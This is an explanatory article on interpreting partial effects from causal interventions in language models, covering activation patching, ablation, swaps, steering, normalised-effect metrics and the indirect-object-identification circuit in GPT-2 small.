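# Interpreting Partial Effects from Causal Interventions on Model Internals

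## Patching, ablation, swapping and steering

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for the internal parts that do a given job, form a hypothesis about them, and test it with a causal intervention, in which they change the network's internal state while it runs and observe the output. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and researchers hypothesize that one part of the model supplies the landmark's identity. If they are right, giving that part the value it has when the prompt mentions the Colosseum should change the answer to "Rome".

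Often the model's score for "Rome" rises and its score for "Paris" falls, but by less than when the prompt itself names the Colosseum. This is a partial effect, meaning one above zero but below the full effect that the hypothesis predicts. Partial effects are normal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that the output after an intervention typically falls somewhere between the outputs for the two prompts.

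### The residual stream and its components

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, which encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

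Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write them as follows, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each read:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. A head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each earlier token, which is how strongly it "attends" to that token, and writes a transformed copy of the information there into the stream at the current position. Separate sets of learned matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers are the model's components.

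The "x +" at the start of each equation is the skip connection. Each component adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so what earlier layers wrote reaches later layers unless some component cancels it by adding its negative. One route, which Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, runs from the token embedding to the output scores without passing through any layer.

Changing an attention head's output changes only one term in a long sum. The other terms still carry information from the original prompt around that head, so later layers receive a mixture of the original and the changed signals. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that the transformer's design guarantees such a bypass for every component, and that for an attention head the bypass includes the other heads in the same layer.

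### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations (the values that its components compute).
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
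3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.

The experimenter then compares the third output with the second. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". This cancels out the effect of components that raise both logits equally, for instance because they signal that the next word should be a place name. Other measures can give different results. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every component in turn to map where patching matters.

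A patch can overwrite a large or small part of the model's internal state. Whole-state patching copies the entire residual stream at one layer and position, and serves as the reference for patches of one part of that state. Smaller patches replace the output of a single MLP layer or head, or of a single neuron. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only chosen later components, while the rest of the model keeps its original values.

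A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that deal with who the person is. It misses components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer is a country, because those have the same values in both runs. Swapping the English Colosseum prompt for an Italian one would instead locate where the model stores the language of the text.

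### Noising and denoising

The three runs above describe denoising, which inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether this restores the clean answer. In the example, we insert an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run and check whether "Paris" returns. Noising instead inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether this disrupts the clean answer. Here, we insert a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and check whether "Paris" disappears.

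According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, as they illustrate with a hypothetical circuit. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

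Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary, since corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because the "Peace" input is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back in full, because the saved value comes from a run in which everything before the neuron was clean. A successful denoising patch at a late component therefore includes the effects of earlier components. The head and the embedding here behave like a logical AND. When components are redundant, they behave like an OR, and denoising identifies each of them while noising them one at a time identifies none.

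### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's information and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Unlike noising with the Colosseum prompt, which pushes the model towards a rival answer, ablation is meant to leave the component with no information favouring either answer.

The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and they suggest that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name. The choice of reference set therefore determines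 what the ablation removes. The third version, resample ablation, takes the replacement value from a run on an unrelated input. Researchers can also ablate a single direction in the residual stream by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it.

### Swaps

A swap replaces the representation of one concept with that of another and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researcher first needs a direction in the residual stream for each concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses one direction per vocabulary word. The researchers compute each direction by averaging, over a thousand prompts, the effect of small changes in the residual stream on the model's scores for that word.

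Call the two directions v_s (source) and v_t (target), put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let h be the residual stream vector. The procedure reads off two coordinates, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V; they are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best account for h. It then exchanges the two coordinates and writes the difference back:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ swaps the two entries of c.

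If h contains 6 units of "soccer" and 1 unit of "rugby" before the swap, it contains 1 unit of "soccer" and 6 units of "rugby" afterwards. The part of h at right angles to both directions does not change. Researchers then check whether the model's answer changes to match. In one of the study's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" when told to think of a sport and name it. After a swap at all token positions, it answered "Rugby".

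### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, without overwriting the original content. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted the model's activations on the second prompt from those on the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the stream while the model processed another prompt. They then measured the effect on the text the model generated. When they added a wedding vector at the most effective layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

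*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) averages activations over many prompts in two sets, A showing the behaviour to suppress and B showing the behaviour to elicit. The steering vector v is the mean activation on B minus the mean activation on A, and the intervention replaces the activation x with x + αv. The coefficient α sets the strength, or dose. At α = 1, the intervention shifts x by the average natural difference between the two sets, which makes that difference a convenient unit. Experimenters can use much larger values. Turner and colleagues describe coefficients of up to about 15 as typical, although a coefficient of 1 was enough in their wedding example.

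### The normalised effect

A change of two logits means little by itself. To say how far an intervention got, researchers divide the change by the largest change they had reason to expect:

normalised effect = (patched − baseline) / (target − baseline)

Each term is a value of the output measure, usually the logit difference. The baseline is the run that receives the intervention, measured before the intervention. The target is the run that the patched run should match if the hypothesis is right. In denoising, the baseline is the corrupted run and the target is the clean run, and in noising the roles are reversed. The denominator is the total effect, which is the change in the output measure when the whole input changes. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the output measure, and a score of 1 means it produced the total effect. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

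In an invented example, the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 4 lower on the Colosseum prompt, so the logit differences are 4 and −4. Patching one head's output from the clean Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run raises the latter's logit difference to 0. The normalised effect is (0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 4/8, or 50%. The model strongly favoured "Rome" before the patch and now gives the two cities equal probability.

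### The IOI task

Many published experiments on partial effects use the same small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in the same small model, GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues found that across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

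A simple rule for solving the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the output, to identify a circuit of 26 heads that roughly implements this rule. A circuit is a subset of components that together perform a task. Their corrupted prompts had the same form but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. The table lists the main groups of heads in the order information flows through them. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

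| Group | Heads | Where they act | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0; less sharply 0.10 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9; less sharply 5.8, 5.9 | The second "John" | Produce the same kind of signal by another method, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
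| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last token | Pass the signal on, so that the name movers attend less to "John" (S stands for the subject of the sentence) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | The last token | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |

The other eight heads are backup name movers, which mostly matter when the name movers are disabled. Two measurements give direct evidence for the name movers. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

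Patching the S-inhibition heads gave an early and unusually clear example of a partial effect. Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals about the repeated name, which name it is and where it first appeared. They constructed prompts that reversed one signal or both, and patched the S-inhibition outputs from those prompts into normal runs. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with only the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with only the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. If the last figure counts as the full effect, the normalised effects of the single reversals are 27% and 68%. We know why each single reversal had only a partial effect, because the experimenters designed it to change only one of the two signals. The two effects nearly add up to the full effect.

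The circuit is incomplete. It keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is ablated, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLP layers contribute, although the model fails at the task without them. Researchers still use the circuit as a test bed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, since Wang and colleagues traced it by hand and also ablated heads in groups, which later, more automated studies tend to skip.

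### A patch that moves the answer halfway

Suppose, then, that someone claims a certain component carries the answer, patches it, and gets a normalised effect of 50%. Several explanations are open:

- The yardstick may mislead, for when the two prompts mirror each other, as in the landmark example, a patch that merely erased the answer would also bring the logit difference to zero and score 50%.
- Other components may carry the same information past the patched one.
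- The component's effect may depend on the state of other components, which the patch left as they were.
- Later components may react to the intervention and offset part of it.
- The output may respond to the internal state in a curve, with a threshold or a ceiling, so that half the effect does not correspond to half the dose.
- The direction that the researcher changed may match the concept only in part.

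The list leaves out "the component is half responsible" because that claim assumes responsibility divides into shares that add up to a whole. This holds if the output is the sum of what each component contributes, in which case noising and denoising give the same percentage. It fails when contributions combine in other ways. Suppose the output is the product of two signals, each equal to 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, so that the output is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Denoising one signal raises the output from 1 to 2, a normalised effect of 33%. Noising the same signal lowers it from 4 to 2, an effect of 67%. The two signals play identical roles, so their "shares" sum to 67% under denoising and 133% under noising.

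Real heads show larger gaps. In the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that denoising name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowers the difference by only 0.294. The head ranks as the most important in the model under denoising but twelfth under noising.

Some effects hold steady when other parts of the model change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot determine whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after a change in a head upstream of it. They therefore intervened on two heads together. With the name mover's output held at fixed values, altering an S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory.

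## What counts as a full effect

Some partial effects result from how the effect is calculated. The normalised effect depends on the output measure, how the researcher averages over prompts, which run serves as the target, and the value that the intervention writes into the model. Changing one of these can make an apparently failed patch look successful, even though the network itself is the same.

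### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

In a noising experiment, the logit difference might be +3 on the clean run and −3 on the target run. If the hypothesis predicts that the patch will bring it to −3, but it only reaches +1, the normalised effect is (1 − 3) / (−3 − 3), or 33%.

The researcher could also have measured probability. Considering only the two competing answers, a logit difference of d gives the first answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This is 95.3% at +3, 73.1% at +1 and 4.7% at −3, so the patch covers about 24% of the distance in probability. It scores 0% on accuracy because the model still prefers the first answer. A patch that reaches −1 scores higher on all three measures, but their order reverses, with accuracy now giving the highest score and logit difference the lowest.

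| Logit difference after the patch | Score on logit difference | Score on two-way probability | Score on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (no effect) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| +1 | 33% | 24% | 0% |
| −1 | 67% | 76% | 100% |
| −3 (full effect) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Probability follows an S-shaped curve, so the same change in logits shifts it more when the two answers are about equally likely than when one is far ahead. Wider margins increase the disagreement between logit difference and probability. If the logit difference is +8 in the clean run and the target is −8, a patch that reaches +4 scores 25% on logit difference and less than 2% on probability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models distinguish animate from inanimate things, reports that probability-based measures compressed the numbers, and uses an average logit difference instead.

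Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the IOI task, their corrupted prompts left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the negative threshold at −0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 reached only −0.022 and went undetected, although logit difference detected it. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability of the right name started at 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both negative name movers.

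The choice of measure also affected where in a sentence the patches seemed to matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They recommended logit difference as the default.

Logit difference can also mislead, because it compares only two tokens. A patch can raise "Rome" above "Paris" while a third word becomes the model's answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore adds a probability difference for tasks in which other tokens take up much of the probability. When many answers are correct, such as any year later than a given one, the paper subtracts the total probability of the incorrect answers from that of the correct ones. The same run of the model yields logits and probabilities,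 so reporting both takes almost no extra computation.

### Averages that hide different kinds of prompts

Published percentages are usually averages over many prompts. Suppose the clean and target values are again +3 and −3, and a patch has an average effect of 50%. Every prompt may have moved from +3 to 0, or half may have moved all the way to −3 while the other half stayed at +3. The mean logit difference is 0 and the mean probability is 50% in both cases.

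A patch that moves every prompt halfway needs a different explanation from one that flips half of the prompts. In the first case, something limits the patch on every prompt, such as another route that carries the same information. In the second, the hypothesis may be right for the prompts that flip and wrong for the rest. A plot of the individual scores distinguishes the two cases. Accuracy does not do so reliably, because when every prompt moves halfway, the scores can land just above or below 0, and about half of the prompts will then flip too.

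The IOI circuit's score of 87% is an average over many sentences, and it conceals wide variation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at single sentences and found that the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Scores were consistently higher for one order of the two names than for the other, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller et al. concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

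Such outliers arise when the total effect on a prompt is close to zero, because normalising divides by the total effect. Suppose the total effect is 10 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and a patch produces changes of 5 and 1 logits. Dividing the average change by the average total effect gives 57%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. The original IOI study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

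Researchers handle small denominators in different ways. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides one average by the other. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops prompt pairs with small denominators before calculating a percentage for each pair, which in one task left 229 of 256 pairs. Dropping pairs gives steadier numbers, but the result describes only the prompts on which the two runs clearly differ.

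### Interchange intervention accuracy

Many researchers write their hypothesis as a causal model, with a few named variables and rules that connect them. To test it, they run the network on a base input and a source input. In the part of the network that supposedly carries one variable, they replace the base run's activations with the source run's. They make the same substitution in the causal model to get a predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

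Studies differ in what they count as a match. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, require only that the patched network prefer the source answer to the base answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, requires the predicted token to beat every other token in the vocabulary. Under either rule, IIA applies a threshold, so a patch that moves every prompt 40% of the way can score 0%. The number-comparison study found sites where the logits moved while IIA stayed near zero.

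An IIA of 60% or 80% is hard to interpret by itself. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds almost without exception:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes do not count against the hypothesis.
2. Choose a site that may carry the variable.
3. Patch between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both results match the prediction. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
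4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens in the input. One site looked as if it might carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. But this held mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. In those cases the final answer equals C, and a separate search confirmed that the site carried C.

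Such a site can have a high IIA without ever carrying the answer. Suppose that A, B and C are each true half of the time, independently, and that the patch transfers only C. The prediction is always right when C is true in the source. When C is false, the prediction is right if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens five times in eight. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81.

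In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The linked group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. When Li and colleagues selected inputs by position alone, the IIA was 90%. Selecting them with a classifier that used features of the model's internal state raised it to 98%.

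High accuracy within a group can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city, and the one they found had an IIA of only 14.3%. Two groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, scored about 98%. But when both cities in a pair share a language, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay the same, so a patch that did nothing would pass. They treated the subspace as a failure because it did not support swaps between languages. The positions in the Gemma test are better evidence because the predicted answer does change between inputs within the group.

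Even an IIA of 100% does not establish the whole hypothesis. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, note that IIA checks only the output, so variables in the middle of the causal model may still behave wrongly. It also does not test whether the parts that the hypothesis leaves out are irrelevant. They constructed six pairs of explanations, each with a valid version and a subtly wrong one. IIA distinguished the valid version from the wrong one in two pairs, while a measure that also disturbs the left-out parts did so in all six.

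### The total effect as a denominator

A score of 100% normally means that the patch produced the total effect. Whether a patch could have reached 100% depends on the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish complete cuts, which are sites that every route to the output must pass through, from partial cuts, which some routes bypass.

An ordinary transformer has two kinds of complete cut. One is the residual stream at every token position of a single layer, if the two prompts have the same length and their positions line up. The other is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, from which the model computes its next-token scores. At a complete cut, the effect of patching the whole state, G, equals the total effect, T.

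Everything after the cut depends only on the states at the cut and on things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights. A patch that copies in all the states at the cut from the source run must therefore produce the source run's output. This holds for every pair of prompts, however non-linear the network is. If a whole-state patch at a complete cut does not score 100%, there is a mistake in the code or the calculation.

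Most published patches act at one position in one layer, which is a partial cut unless the patch is at the last position after the last layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". A second version replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words, and the output measure compares the scores of "terrible" and "great". At layer 2, patching the entire state at either word moves this measure about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still carries the original opinion.

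A subspace that carried all of the sentiment at "cherished" would therefore score about 50% against the total effect. Two ratios separate the limits of the site from the limits of the subspace. If e is the effect of patching the subspace, then:

e / T = (e / G) × (G / T)

The first ratio on the right is the fraction of the site's available effect that the subspace produces, and the second is the fraction of the total effect that is available at the site. An overall score of 50% may come from a subspace that produces all of the effect available at a site that gives half of the total, or from one that produces half of the effect at a site that gives all of it.

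The available effect can be very small. By layer 10, most of the information about the review has moved away from the verb, and whole-state patching there produces only 9% of the total effect. A subspace that scores 8% against T at that site therefore produces nearly all of the available effect.

G can also be larger than T. In Pythia-410m, on the same kind of review, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the full states at the positions of the adjective and the verb and got 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Patching the remaining positions as well would have to return the score to 100%, so the changes at those positions must reduce the effect. Pythia-410m was the only one of seven models to exceed 100% in this test. Since G can be smaller or larger than T at a partial cut, G at the same site is a better reference than T for a patch of one part of the state, although a learned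 direction can exceed even G.

Some experiments have no run that gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the predicted answer differs from the answer to the clean prompt. The researchers still divide each effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, 10 to 13 logits on average, but only to put different sites on a common scale. They state that a full effect need not equal 1.

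Steering has a similar problem, since adding a vector does not imitate any particular run. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compares steering on a shuffled prompt with a patch that replaces the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt after every remaining layer. A score of 1 means that steering improved the answer as much as this patch did. Steering can score above 1 because the patch does not set an upper limit on improvement.

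### What an ablation puts in place of the original

Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across prompts, while zero ablation removes that part too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that the two therefore test different notions of importance. Miller and colleagues explain that zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next. With mean ablation, the researcher takes that prediction as given and tests how the model picks the right name.

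Zero ablation and resample ablation give different results on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection in the transformer supplies information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears necessary. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy from another input, so the connection appears irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zero ablation measures the effect of removing the information, while resample ablation measures the effect of swapping in the information from another input.

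The replacement value can also cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation lowers performance. Deletion removes information the model needed, and spoofing inserts misleading information. If a head's output is replaced with one from a sentence about Alice, later layers may process the current sentence as if it were about Alice. The new value may also conflict with other components' outputs, which may produce internal states that never occurred in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes activates a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs.

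To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over inputs. This method, called optimal ablation, finds the constant a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about the input. Optimal ablation removes as much information as zero, mean or resample ablation, so any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

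For the median component in the IOI task, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. On these figures, about two thirds of the apparent importance under mean ablation, and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation, came from the inserted value. Optimal ablation may not remove spoofing entirely, since any constant might carry some information to later layers, but it still gives a tighter upper bound on how much a component's information matters.

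The choice of ablation method matters most when researchers replace nearly everything in the model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, traced the neurons and attention channels behind individual predictions in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Removing the traced set changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resampling. Keeping only the traced set and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resampling.

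Zero looks best in the second test for a reason unrelated to the traced set. Oskin found that most of what the model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting. Setting everything outside the traced set to zero removes these negative contributions, which can raise the token's logit above its value in the intact model.

The IOI circuit's 87% depends just as much on method. It came from mean-ablating whole components outside the circuit, at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resampling, and lower scores again when they ablated at every position. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they kept the circuit's token positions.

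The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for mathematical word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and general performance fell by about 1% with both.

### How the corrupted prompt sets the baseline

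In denoising, the corrupted run is the baseline, so the score also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods in 2023. Token replacement changes a key word to a similar one, as in the landmark example. Gaussian noising adds large random numbers to the word's embedding.

On 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring MLP layers around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL after adding noise produced a clear peak, two to five times as high as the peak with token replacement. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. With noise, duplicate-token head 0.10 even appeared to hurt performance, although it helps on clean prompts.

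The contrast was clearest for the S-inhibition heads, where restoring their clean outputs recovered 104% of the logit difference after token replacement but only 49% after noise. Before the heads were restored, the name movers in the noised prompts put 0.26 of their attention on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one, compared with 0.58 on the right name in clean prompts. Restoring the S-inhibition heads returned this attention almost to normal after token replacement but not after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also sends corrupted information to the name movers by other paths, which the patch does not correct. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

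## Several routes carrying the same information

Even when measured on a well-chosen scale, a patch can have only a partial effect because other components carry the same information. Suppose two attention heads both copy the landmark's identity to the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in". If we replace one head's output with its value from the Colosseum prompt, the other head still identifies the landmark as the Eiffel Tower. How much the answer changes depends on how later layers combine the two signals.

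### AND, OR and adding

Let each head's signal be 1 when it has its clean value and 0 when it has its corrupted value. Let the output run from 0 (the corrupted run's result) to 1 (the clean run's result). There are three simple ways to combine the signals:

- AND: the output is 1 only if both signals are 1.
- OR: the output is 1 if at least one signal is 1.
- Adding: each signal contributes a fixed amount whatever the other one is, here 0.6 for head A and 0.4 for head B.

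The normalised effects are then:

| Rule | Denoise A | Denoise B | Denoise both | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adding | 60% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Heimersheim and Nanda note that components in series can form an AND, as when a later head depends on an earlier one, and that components in parallel can form an OR.

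Only adding gives single-head effects that sum to 100%. To see why, write f(a, b) for the output when the signals are a and b. Denoising A has the effect f(1,0) − f(0,0), and denoising B has the effect f(0,1) − f(0,0). Their sum equals the total effect, f(1,1) − f(0,0), only if

f(1,0) − f(0,0) = f(1,1) − f(0,1).

The left side is the effect of A when B is corrupted, and the right side is the effect of A when B is clean. The two are equal only if A's effect doesn't depend on B, which is what it means for the effects to add. Noising leads to the same equation.

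Under all three rules, the effects of denoising A and noising B sum to 100%. Both interventions leave A clean and B corrupted, but denoising A starts from the corrupted run, while noising B starts from the clean run. If the two heads account for all of the total effect, a large effect from denoising A therefore guarantees a small effect from noising B, so the second result is not independent evidence.

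Redundancy can also produce partial effects when the heads combine only roughly like an OR. Suppose each head contributes 0.7 and later layers cap the sum at 1. Denoising either head restores 70% of the effect, and noising either removes 30%. A researcher who saw only the 30% might look for other components to explain the remaining 70%, even though either head alone can produce 70% of the effect.

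### Finding the gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this asymmetry to classify connections between components. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as adding.

They then tested the labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two adding connections did much more damage than removing one.

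The OR connections into a component came almost only from components with the same function, while the AND connections typically came from components with different functions. This fits the idea that OR connections are interchangeable. However, the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some adding connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits at similar sizes. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method, so they reflect the method as well as the model.

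Redundancy also affects which circuit a search finds. Many searches try removing connections one at a time and keep only those whose removal matters. When either of two inputs is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR), removing the first has no effect, so the search discards it. Removing the second then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps it. Which input the search keeps therefore depends on the order in which it tests them. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour while omitting a route that the model also uses.

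### Heads that cannot flip the answer alone

Components that simply add can look redundant if researchers count only changed answers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this with a construction. In its two-component version, the components add to a score whose sign determines the answer. Each component contributes −0.5 on one prompt, for a score of −1, and +1 on the other, for a score of +2.

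Patching one component from the second prompt into the first raises the score from −1 to +0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting that component's contribution raises the score only to −0.5, which does not flip it. The components add, and each patch produces exactly half of the total effect, but the answers follow the pattern of an OR because either patch is sufficient and neither component is necessary. The two interventions give different results because patching changes a component by the difference between its values on the two prompts, while deletion changes it by its value on one prompt.

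The same issue arises in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. The researchers showed each model recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry was in the image (blue) or what colour a strawberry usually is (red), and analysed only images for which the model answered both questions correctly.

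They patched activations between the two questions and identified a small set of "promoting" heads, which pushed the answer towards the one for the question the activation came from. They then set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token, separately and all together, and counted how often the answer to the "usually" question changed from the remembered colour to the one in the image.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
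|---|---|---|
| Promoting heads | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by ablating all of them | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |

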